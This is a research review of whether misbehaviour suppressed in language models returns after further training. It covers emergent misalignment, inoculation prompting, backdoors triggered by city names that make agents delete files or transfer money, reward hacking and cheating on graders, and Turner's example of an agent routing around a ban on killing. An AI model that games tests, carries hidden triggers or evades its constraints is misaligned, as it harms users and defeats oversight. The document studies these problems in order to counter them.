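Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example can make it misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model that has learned to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies in *Conditional misalignment*: mixing in harmless examples, training on harmless examples afterwards, and adding an instruction that makes the bad behavior expected. All three made misaligned answers to ordinary questions rare. The researchers then added cues from the bad examples to the questions.

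None of the remedies penalized bad answers. The models learned by imitating sample answers throughout, so training made bad answers less likely only by making other answers more likely.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

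In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked them eight general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. In half of the tests, they added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to write its answer as a Python string. The first two rows of the table show the results, and the other rows cover the experiments described below.

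| Training | Model | Cue added to the questions | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | About 0.04% | 0.41% |
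| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Question framed as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The amount of chat in the mix made little difference to GPT-4o. With 10% chat, its misalignment on ordinary questions was already below 0.4%. Raising the share of chat to 80% reduced misalignment under the coding prompt only from 25.0% to 22.3%.

Mixing therefore did not remove the misalignment, but this is not a clear case of renewal, because the models never went through a stage in which misalignment spread and then declined. They learned the bad behavior and its limits at the same time, like a rat that earns food for pressing a lever in one box but never in another. The rat learns to discriminate between the boxes and presses only in the first, without the pressing ever being suppressed and then recovering.

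### Harmless examples after harmful ones

Training a model on insecure code and then on chat is much closer to ABA renewal, in which an animal returns to the place where it learned a response. The chat examples contained no bad code, and the coding prompt recreated part of the original setting. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about ten times as often with that prompt as without it.

The tenfold rise overstates the resemblance to the renewal of lever pressing in rats, because the rate without the coding prompt was close to zero. Dubiński and colleagues trained three models and sampled 100 answers from each to each of the eight questions, or 2,400 answers in each condition. The 0.41% rate with the coding prompt is about ten misaligned answers, compared with about one without it. By contrast, models trained on a mix with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers a quarter of the time under the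 same prompt. The chat examples had apparently eliminated nearly all the misalignment in the coding context too, although none of them involved code.

This is better evidence of removal than the mixed training provides, but the questions measured broad misalignment, not whether the models still wrote insecure code when asked for a program. Other coding cues also brought out more misalignment than ordinary questions did, so the Python instruction may not have been the strongest cue. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 even after about 43,000 chat examples.

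The order of training probably matters because it changes what the model is rewarded for learning. In a mixed dataset, the insecure code keeps reinforcing bad behavior in coding contexts while the chat examples train against it elsewhere. The model can fit both sets of examples only by telling the contexts apart. Once training on the insecure code stops, nothing maintains the behavior, and changes to weights that the two contexts share can weaken it in both. Luo and colleagues likewise found that their model hardly ever returned to its old grammatical rules when given text from the original language.

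### Instructions that excuse the behavior

Inoculation prompting takes training examples of bad behavior and adds an instruction asking for that behavior, so that it looks like obedience. Developers hope the model will connect the behavior with the instruction and otherwise stay the same. Anthropic has used the technique in training its Claude models.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The model later gave misaligned answers under innocent prompts, including one that told it to be truth-seeking, and the rate reached 31% under some prompts. The innocent prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained to write secure code, so the prompts alone did not cause the misaligned answers.

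One dataset combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all 90 in an unusual format. Models trained on it identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when asked for their name in that format. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this in nine of ten models when they were tested without the instruction. Including it in the test raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back in many answers. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of that prompt brought it back.

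Inoculation teaches a model the behavior under one instruction and relies on it not spreading to prompts without that instruction. The method isn't meant to remove the behavior, so its return under the same instruction is expected. Its return under the opposite instruction is a bigger problem for developers, because it suggests that a few shared words can trigger the behavior, whatever they mean. A developer would struggle to list every prompt that might contain those words.

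The problem was smaller when the training more closely resembled reinforcement learning. In one test, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions when instructed to. After it imitated another model's false answers, 21.6% of its answers to the eight general questions were misaligned under that instruction. The rate was 11.6% when it imitated its own false answers instead, and reworded instructions then produced no misalignment. Including written reasoning in the examples also helped, with a rate of 3.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with 18.4% in an earlier version of the experiment without reasoning.

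### Sleeper agents and other backdoors

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models backdoors and then tried to remove them. They used training on good sample answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that produce bad behavior and penalize that behavior. The backdoor survived all three methods in some models. They also found evidence that adversarial training had taught models to recognize their trigger more precisely.

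A reward penalty acts only on the outputs a model samples, so it can't act on a backdoor whose trigger never appears in training. It is therefore less surprising when such a backdoor survives than when a repeatedly penalized behavior does.

Later experiments found that backdoors are often less durable. In attempts to replicate the original experiment with Llama models, the results depended on the model, the optimizer and how the backdoor was installed, and some of these differences were the opposite of what the original experiment found.

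Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied what happens to one backdoor when a model acquires another. Their models used software tools, and a trigger such as the name of a city could make them delete files or transfer money. Across 115 experiments, installing a second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. Otherwise, the first trigger still worked fully or in part, or it now set off the second backdoor's action. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the first backdoor never survived intact.

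Huang and colleagues then trained the models to respond normally to the second trigger. This reduced the first backdoor's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, although the training never included the first trigger. The tests presented the first trigger directly, so they are a stricter check for renewal than ordinary questions would be. In a model the researchers examined internally, words related to the first trigger still ranked high in the middle layers after the harmful action had stopped. The model could apparently still detect the trigger, but detecting it no longer led to the harmful action.

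### Clean examples that strengthen a trigger

Even if harmless examples limit where a bad behavior appears, they can make it stronger in the contexts where it remains, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*.

Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up traits from another copy of itself through data like this. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names. Extra training on the original 5,000 lists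 did not have this effect, and training on twenty times as many lists of the same kind produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

The effect also occurred with misconduct. In the bad examples, the assistant had gamed its grading criteria under an inoculation prompt. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. Before training, 4.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned. The rate was 6.7% after training on bad examples alone, and 15.7% after training on a dataset of the same size with only 20% bad examples. Under the ordinary prompt, it stayed at about 4.5%.

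Clarke and colleagues relate this to cue competition in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Suppose the number task and the name Michael always occur together with the trait, and that the learning rates are 0.30 for the task and 0.03 for the name, since a name is a small part of the prompt. Their associations with the trait rise until they add up to 1, with about 0.91 for the task and 0.09 for the name. A chat prompt that mentions Michael but has no number task therefore produces almost none of the trait. If training also includes trials with the task but without the name or the trait, the task's association falls toward zero. This leaves the name to account for the trait, so the name's association rises toward 1.

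An animal in the same arrangement would receive shocks after a loud tone and a dim light together, but none after the tone alone. Each tone without a shock is an extinction trial for the tone and leads the animal to fear the light more. The comparison suggests that any training that discourages misconduct only where some cue is absent might make the cue a more reliable trigger for it, although Clarke and colleagues used clean examples and did not test penalties.

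Their own model is a regression, in which the share of the trait that a prompt with the trigger brings out is

1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a share of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%. Unrelated clean examples (q = 0) don't change the share, which is consistent with the experiment, where general instruction data produced no German.

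Neither calculation explains all the results. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German trait without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples, but further training would not change how the Rescorla-Wagner rule divides the association. The optimizer also mattered. Clarke and colleagues used archaic bird names to teach Qwen3-8B a nineteenth-century persona. AdamW, the usual optimizer, tied the persona to the name Michael, while plain gradient descent taught the persona without tying it to the name. This fits the earlier arithmetic of shared and context features, in which plain gradient descent gives a weak cue a smaller share of the learning than Adam does.

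### Penalties during reinforcement learning

To repeat the rat experiment with a network, researchers would reward a behavior in one context, penalize it in a second until it became rare, and then, without more training, test for it in the first context and in a third. They would also need a comparison model that had never received the original reward. Existing work with reinforcement learning covers only parts of this design.

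*Countdown-Code* found that penalizing cheating on arithmetic puzzles reduced a different form of cheating when the models were later tested on ordinary programming problems. The models could cheat on the puzzles by rewriting the file that checked their answers, and on the programming problems by copying expected results from the visible tests into their programs. As the penalty on the puzzles increased, cheating fell from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another.

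The penalty during reinforcement learning could have stopped the models from learning most of the cheating, so that result doesn't show that it removed an established habit. The models had seen a few examples of cheating beforehand, but they began reinforcement learning with cheating rates near zero. Without a penalty, rewards then raised the rate above 80% in some models.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao and colleagues likewise prevented cheating from spreading by penalizing drift from the model's original behavior under a reference prompt. Cheating fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept the accuracy gains from reinforcement learning. Because this penalty was also applied during learning, the result provides little evidence about what survives a penalty applied afterward.

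Their other experiments suggest where the effects of training should carry over. They taught two models four behaviors, including cheating and mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts. A behavior spread more widely if the training prompt put the model in nearly the same internal state as having no system prompt. Prompts that moved the model farther from that default state tended to keep the behavior more confined to the prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

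Zhao and colleagues also changed this distance. They first trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then taught it to cheat under that prompt. When they skipped the first step, cheating was 18.5 percentage points more common under the playful prompt than under others. The first step eliminated this difference. If penalties follow the same pattern, penalizing misconduct under a default prompt should suppress it more widely than penalizing it under an unusual one.

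Reinforcement learning can also confine misconduct to certain contexts without a separate suppression stage. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with GRPO on advice to simulated users. Some users wanted approval for a harmful plan, such as starting to smoke to stay thin, and rated the advice accordingly, while others were cautious. Models learned to encourage the approval-seeking users more than the cautious ones, in some cases from writing style alone. Tests with cautious users would have missed much of this harmful encouragement. Larger models showed a bigger difference in how they treated the two groups when they had to rely on style, but a smaller one when they played a therapist and the prompt described the user's vulnerability.

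The closest match to renewal comes from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). Models had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit loopholes in their tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. Further reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human preferences, then trained them to behave safely on chat-like prompts. Their misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which they carried out tasks as agents.

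In this case reward had produced the original problem, and later training discouraged its effects in a different setting. The 70% is the worst result among several tests, but it is far more than the trace that remained in GPT-4o after 10,000 chat examples. The later training rewarded good answers as well as penalizing bad ones, so it is unclear how much the penalties contributed. The two experiments differ in their models and tests as well as in how the misconduct was learned, so they can't show whether misconduct learned through reward is harder to remove than misconduct learned by imitation.

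## Does further training bring suppressed behaviors back, and what makes suppression last?

Developers and users often train a model further after its release to teach it a new skill or undo its safety training. This can bring a suppressed behavior back in two ways. The new examples may teach the behavior again, or unrelated examples may weaken whatever was suppressing it. He and colleagues, whose hint-following model was compared with rats earlier, tested both possibilities after suppressing misbehavior with several methods.

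### Two models trained to misbehave

Their first model organism was the one trained to follow misleading hints. The hints included remarks from experts, system notes, pieces of grading code and data fields that gave the wrong option as the verified answer. The model learned from sample answers that contained ordinary reasoning with a few sentences inserted in the middle. In those sentences, the writer notices the hint, decides to follow it and then carries on as if solving the problem. Because He and colleagues knew the trigger, they could target it directly. Their suppression data consisted of 1,000 new questions with misleading hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the true answer.

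The second model organism, GPT-OSS-20B trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, had no obvious trigger. Of its answers to eight open-ended questions, 29.5% were misaligned, compared with about 1.5% for the original model. For example, when a user complained of boredom, it suggested expired medications. To suppress this behavior, He and colleagues used 500 general questions about topics such as tax fraud, discrimination and medical problems, with safe and helpful answers from Claude Opus 4.6.

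He and colleagues compared GRPO and gradient ascent with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the good answers. Gradient ascent worked poorly. After it, GPT-OSS-20B still followed 44.7% of the hints. Applying it to the second organism's own misaligned answers left misalignment at 32.1%, slightly higher than before.

### Practice at recovering

He and colleagues also proposed a method called Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL). Once GRPO has made cheating rare, nearly every answer the model samples begins well, so the model gets almost no practice at recovering from a bad beginning. If later training makes it start to cheat again, it may carry on.

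PEARL provides that practice. Before suppression begins, the cheating model answers each question 50 times, and the experimenters keep the answers that follow the hint. During training, the model answers each question from the start, as in GRPO. It also writes four continuations of each of two beginnings, which are recorded cheating answers cut off at random points within the first 256 tokens. A beginning might stop just after the decision to follow the hint. A continuation earns +1 if it still reaches the true answer and −1 if it gives the planted one.

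PEARL compares each continuation only with others that begin with the same recorded text. Training changes the probabilities of the tokens the model writes but not those of the recorded text, so the model learns to recover from the recorded mistake without learning to make it. PEARL therefore trains the model in situations that an ordinary reward penalty would miss, but only for the kinds of misbehavior that the experimenters have recorded.

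### More cheating lessons and unrelated lessons

The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B cheated after suppression and after further training, averaged over three runs. The "supervised recovery" control uses the same kind of bad beginnings as PEARL but has the model imitate a fixed correction.

| Suppression method | After suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
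|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Supervised recovery | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | Not reported |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL did best at every stage, and the control suggests that exposure to bad beginnings does not fully explain its success. But PEARL also sampled up to twelve answers per question, while GRPO sampled four. When He and colleagues had GRPO sample eight, it ended above 20% after the 2,000 cheating examples, so extra sampling may explain much of the difference.

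PEARL's advantage also came largely from its lower starting point. This is clearer in the odds of cheating, which are the probability of cheating divided by the probability of not cheating. Training on the unrelated examples roughly doubled the odds after all three main methods. Training on the 2,000 cheating examples multiplied them by about 14 after PEARL, 9 after supervised fine-tuning and 8 after GRPO. PEARL reduced cheating more than the other methods, but by this measure it did not make cheating harder to bring back. These factors are rough because each rate is based on only about 115 questions, so 2.0% is just two or three questions.

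On the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning suppressed cheating more durably than PEARL. After training on 500 cheating examples, both methods had a cheating rate of about 7.5%, but after 2,000 examples the rate was lower with supervised fine-tuning. He et al. attribute this to suppression data that targeted the hints directly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same data gave supervised fine-tuning no such advantage on GPT-OSS-20B.

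GRPO alone left Qwen3-4B cheating 74.8% of the time. Surprisingly, further training on 6,000 mathematics and coding problems reduced the rate to 5.2%, although none of the problems involved hints. The model's accuracy on questions without hints also doubled, to 50.8%. Practice in careful reasoning can evidently reduce hint-following. The small rise in GPT-OSS-20B's cheating after the same training is therefore hard to interpret, especially because He and colleagues did not report how these problems affect the original model.

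The effect of unrelated training probably also depends on what it contains. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about fictional characters, each with two distinctive behaviors. One character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. After training on the documents alone, the models showed both behaviors rarely or never. When the models then learned only to explain science in Ducky's style, they also began urging users to let their friendships go. Across three characters and two models, the second behavior appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. When Qwen3.5-9B was instead trained on similar behaviors that the documents did not mention, the second behavior appeared at most 10% of the time.

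Hahm and colleagues' result shows that a behavior can stay at 0% in a model until training on something apparently harmless brings it out. They had not suppressed anything, so this is not reactivation. A set of mathematics and coding problems may be a weak test for a link between such training and the behavior.

### Retraining on insecure code

In the insecure-code experiment, unlike the hint experiment, He and colleagues included a control by giving the same retraining to the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never learned to misbehave. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the eight general questions. GRPO and PEARL both began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning in this experiment.

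| Model | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Here PEARL's rate of misaligned answers started lower and barely moved. It also stayed lowest on 48 other questions and when different models judged the answers. In the fairest comparison, PEARL and GRPO each used 24 sampled answers per question and no supervised warmup. The effects of both methods lasted well. After 18,000 insecure-code examples, GRPO's rate was 1.5% and PEARL's was 0.12%, or about twelve misaligned answers in 800 compared with one.

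Unrelated reasoning examples did not bring this misalignment back. After supervised fine-tuning, they reduced it from 3.6% to 0.9%.

### Did the models relearn faster than they first learned?

The hint experiment shows no savings (faster learning the second time) when relearning is measured in training examples. GPT-OSS-20B reached a cheating rate of 70.3% after its first 2,000 cheating examples, but the suppressed models reached only 22% to 36% after the same number.

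The count is misleading because the training settings differed. The original model went through its examples three times in batches of 32, or about 188 updates to its weights. The suppressed models went through theirs once in batches of 128, or about 16 updates. All of them started at the same learning rate. After suppression with GRPO, the odds of cheating rose about eightfold in 16 updates, whereas the original model's odds had risen less than sevenfold in 188.

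That comparison probably exaggerates the speed of relearning, because learning tends to be fastest at the start. In the insecure-code experiment, the original model made almost half of its total rise in the first 2,000 of 18,000 examples. To measure savings, He and colleagues needed to train the original model on hints with the same settings as the suppressed models. Without that control, the results are consistent with a surviving motivation to cheat but don't demonstrate one. Some of what returned may also have been the original model's ordinary hint-following.

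The insecure-code results do have a matched control, and they show no savings, since every suppressed model in the table relearned the behavior more slowly than the original model learned it. But as with punished rats, slow relearning is weak evidence that the behavior was removed.

The questions measured broad misalignment, not whether the models wrote insecure code. The suppressed models may have gone straight back to writing insecure code, but with this no longer affecting their advice. The suppression data was advice and the retraining data was code, so the models could have learned to treat the two differently. Adding a coding cue to the questions, as Dubiński and colleagues did, would test this.

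He and colleagues also tried training the model to recognize summaries it had written itself. Misalignment then rose from 5.2% to 25.7% over the 18,000 examples, almost as fast as in the original model. Judged by relearning speed alone, this method came closest to removing the misalignment, but it had left more in place than supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or PEARL.

The evidence of savings is better for good behavior. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models to behave well, weakened that behavior with other training, and then trained them to behave well again. The models improved faster the second time in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of their writing.

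Their theory explains how a model can relearn faster even when its behavior looks the same as before. Let S be the probability of a good answer. Among the model's good answers, g_i is the share that take form i, and b_i is the corresponding share among its bad answers. The share of training examples with answer i is p_i. If answers are one token long and the logits are independent, a small step of imitation changes S by

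η × S × (1 − S) × (D + R)

where η is the step size and

D = Σ p_i × (g_i − b_i)

R = (1 − S) × Σ b_i² − S × Σ g_i²

D measures how closely the training examples match the model's good answers rather than its bad ones. R, which Huang and colleagues call the rebound force, depends only on the model's current tendencies.

Suppose two models each give a good answer 10% of the time, and each spreads its bad answers evenly over ten forms. The training examples always contain the same good answer. The first model also spreads its good answers evenly over ten forms, so D + R is 0.10 + 0.08, or 0.18. The second model has been trained on these examples before, and 80% of its good answers match the trained one, so D + R is about 0.83. It starts to improve more than four times as fast as the first, although counting good and bad answers would not distinguish the two models.

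The same equations apply if "good" and "bad" are swapped, so suppressed misconduct could show savings for the same reason. But savings don't always build up over repeated rounds. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) alternately undid and restored a Llama model's safety training five times, and both steps tended to become less effective.

### Correcting bad examples or deleting them

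Supervised fine-tuning suppresses a behavior by teaching the model something to do instead, much as a therapist teaches a child to ask for attention. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) measured how much the replacement matters by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of ordinary chats. Before training, Epifano either deleted some of the bad examples or replaced them with correct answers to the same questions. When all the bad examples were left in place, 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to 56 general questions were misaligned.

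| Share of bad examples changed | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% was not statistically clear, but the other two differences were. At 25%, correction also worked better than deletion in a Gemma model and in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice.

Every model trained for the same number of steps, so after a deletion the remaining bad examples came up more often. That repetition can't explain why correction worked better than deletion. The model with a quarter of its bad examples corrected saw bad advice about 5,140 times, yet it was less misaligned than the model with half deleted, which saw bad advice about 4,570 times.

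Deleting bad examples is a poor match for extinction because the remaining ones still teach the behavior. It is more like rewarding a rat for fewer of its lever presses. Correcting examples is closer to rewarding an alternative behavior, and in a softmax policy, making the correct answer more likely directly makes the bad one less likely. The content of the replacement appears to matter. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers while keeping their advice left misalignment at 29.6%. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers and adding correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 23.1%, about halfway between the results for deletion and correction.

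Epifano found a similar pattern in a model trained on demonstrations of reward hacking. Its hacking score was 63.5 out of 100, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Deleting a quarter of the demonstrations made almost no difference, but replacing that quarter with honest attempts lowered the score by 21 points. The model learned to hack by imitation, so the experiment doesn't test a habit learned from rewards.

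Corrections also worked after a model had become misaligned. Starting from the model with 28.5% misalignment, Epifano ran 107 further updates on one of three sets of examples. Corrections of the original bad answers reduced misalignment to 2.4%, correct answers to other medical questions to 2.5%, and ordinary chat to 14.9%. Retraining on the original questions was therefore unnecessary. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that the new examples didn't need to share the original subject or task either. They misaligned models with examples from one of twelve combinations of subject and task, such as financial advice or medical summaries, and good examples from most of the combinations reduced misalignment to near zero.

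Epifano did not test whether the repairs would survive more training. Resurgence in animals shows that a strong immediate effect may not last. In experiments by He and colleagues, the effects of teaching a replacement behavior through supervised fine-tuning lasted about as well as those of GRPO when GPT-OSS-20B relearned to follow hints, but less well when it relearned from insecure code.

### When the length of the answers does the work

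In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a misaligned model recover quickly, but then found a flaw in their experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. The model seemed to have retained its good behavior through the first round, so that it was easy to restore and then hard to disturb.

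But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They did not establish why length mattered so much. Comparisons of relearning speeds can therefore mislead, because the two rounds of training may differ in more than the behavior they train.

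Epifano's results are less open to this objection. The corrections had to stay within 25% of the length of the answers they replaced, and the ordinary chat in the repair experiment had a similar spread of answer lengths. In the hint experiment, the honest and cheating sample answers used the same kind of reasoning text, and the cheating ones added only a short insertion. The insecure-code experiment did not match formats this way, since it compared prose answers of about 300 words with code.

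### Do models drift back toward pretraining?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a general reason why safety training wears off. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behavior they learned in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. They divide elasticity into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior, and rebound, a faster return to that behavior in models that alignment training has moved further from it.

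The theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training data. Training on new data worsens the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same force.

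To test resistance, the researchers saved copies of Llama models at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers produced the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the difference was only 0.1719 versus 0.1721. To test rebound, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, followed by up to 2,000 bad ones. Models that had received more good examples performed better before the bad examples but ended up worse after them. The initial decline was also steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

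These experiments show that alignment can be easy to reverse, but they are weaker evidence that pretraining causes the reversal. The theorem describes a model that learns from all the datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning happens after pretraining, without the pretraining data. In the rebound experiment, the second round of training used bad examples, so a model that followed them would get worse whether or not it was returning to its pretrained state.

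Huang and colleagues' equations produce rebound without any reference to pretraining. Suppose a model gives good answers 90% of the time and is then trained on bad examples, which are spread evenly over the same ten forms as its own bad answers. If all its good answers take a single form, D + R, which determines how fast the model starts to get worse, is −0.99. If they are spread evenly over ten other forms, it is −0.18, so the first model starts to get worse more than five times as fast. The first model is more confident, so it makes a larger prediction error on each bad example and receives a larger correction. Strongly misaligned models should rebound toward good behavior for the same reason. The derivation covers training by imitation, not by reward, and assumes that the effect of one example on another stays fairly stable.

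Rao and colleagues also found signs of resistance in the opposite direction. Their Qwen model, which had already been through safety training, needed smaller updates to learn safe financial advice than risky advice.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still uses elasticity as an explanation and extends it to individual examples. It argues that the examples with the largest gradients, where the target differs most from what the aligned model would say, do the most to trigger reversion. Prediction errors alone would also explain this. There is therefore better evidence that alignment is fragile than that models have a special tendency to return to their pretrained behavior.

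Even if that claim is right, it applies differently to misconduct that a model learned after pretraining. Drift back toward pretrained behavior could restore toxic language learned from the web, but it would tend to weaken a habit of exploiting loopholes that the model learned from later rewards, unless pretraining had already given it a similar habit.

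## Are motivations taught by penalties weaker than those taught by rewards?

A penalty may teach something too simple to rely on, even if no later training reverses its effect. Alex Turner, who proposed shard theory with Quintin Pope, argues this in *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*. In Turner's example, developers put an AI in realistic situations where it can kill people, and penalize it when it does. Turner assumes the training works and gives the AI a strong motivation, active in many situations, not to kill when it is about to. Turner worries that this prohibition will stay simple while the AI's other motivations develop and eventually lead it to find a way around the prohibition. Turner presents the argument as a guess based on intuition.

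### How a motivation can reinforce itself

The argument starts with a baby who has learned to drink juice when it is in front of her. One day the juice is beside her. She turns, sees it and drinks, so she learns to turn. Once she turns reliably, being near juice leads to a drink, so she learns to go where the juice is. Eventually she can make plans that combine juice with other things she wants, such as seeing friends. Each thing she learns brings her to juice more often, and each drink reinforces the motivation.

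A prohibition seems to lack this property. If the AI is about to kill someone and stops, it avoids a penalty it had predicted, which Turner thinks would reinforce the prohibition a little. In the actor-critic account of avoidance, the same relief teaches a dog to jump. The relief fades as the AI stops expecting the penalty. Holding back also doesn't lead the AI to more situations where it has to hold back.

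A two-step example makes the difference clearer. An agent first decides whether to approach something or stay away, with a 50% chance of each, and staying away earns 0. If it approaches some juice, it may drink it and earn 1. If it approaches a person who is in its way, it may kill them and earn −1. With a step size of 1, the average policy-gradient update raises the logit of the better first choice by 0.25 times the probability of the drink or the killing:

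| | Before the agent learns the second step | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it drinks juice within reach | 10% | 90% |
| Push toward approaching the juice | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Chance that it kills a person in its way | 90% | 10% |
| Push toward staying away from the person | 0.225 | 0.025 |

Turner is right in this example, because learning to drink makes the push to approach juice nine times stronger, while learning not to kill makes the push to stay away nine times weaker. Training does less to teach the agent to plan ahead when the prohibition works better at the last moment.

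### Getting around a prohibition

Turner next points out that the agent still has its other motivations. If it wants to make paperclips, a ban on killing gets in the way of some of its best plans.

Suppose the agent scores a plan by its gain in paperclips minus 10 times how prominent killing is in the agent's representation of the plan, on a scale from 0 to 1. A plan that gains 5 by openly killing people has a prominence of 1, so it scores −5. A harmless plan that gains 2 scores 2. A third plan gains 5 by diverting a town's water to the paperclip factory. People will die, but their deaths are a minor part of how the agent represents the plan, so the prominence is only 0.1 and the plan scores 4. The agent chooses this plan, even though the penalty still has a weight of 10.

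An agent that can modify itself might also try to delete its prohibition on killing. If it predicts that this would lead to killing, the prohibition counts against the plan. But Turner thinks the agent's other motivations could favor a version of the plan in which the killing is not prominent.

Turner concludes that developers should train an AI to want to protect, save or help people instead of training it not to kill. But a wish to protect people could fail in the same way if the agent still barely represents the deaths in the town. The wish would do better only if it made the agent look for dangers to people, as the baby learned to look for juice. This part of the argument depends on the claim that a wish to protect people grows and a prohibition does not.

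One reader of the essay suggested that the wording might be the problem, because not wanting to kill only filters the plans an agent comes up with, whereas wanting not to kill might also generate plans. Another replied that the two phrases mean the same thing in ordinary English. The distinction is still useful, but it concerns what the trained network does rather than how developers phrase the goal.

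### When the agent's choices make a difference

The commenter tailcalled argued that motivations for and against something both grow when the outcome varies with the agent's choices. An agent that keeps well away from people kills nobody whatever it does, so it learns nothing more about not killing. Similarly, someone who always carries a juice dispenser has juice whatever they do, so their motivation to seek juice won't grow. It also won't grow in a desert with no juice to find.

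*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that if the answers a model is likely to give to a prompt all earn about the same reward, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, whether that reward is high or low.

Another commenter compared the motivation to drink juice with the motivation to avoid moldy food. Avoiding moldy food can also require planning, since it can involve throwing out old food, buying fresh ingredients and cooking them. The commenter suggested that the real difference is how rare the good outcomes are. Few situations involve drinking juice, so an agent has to work to reach one, whereas in most situations it is not killing anyone. If it were very easy to kill people by accident, a prohibition on killing might develop in the same way as the juice motivation.

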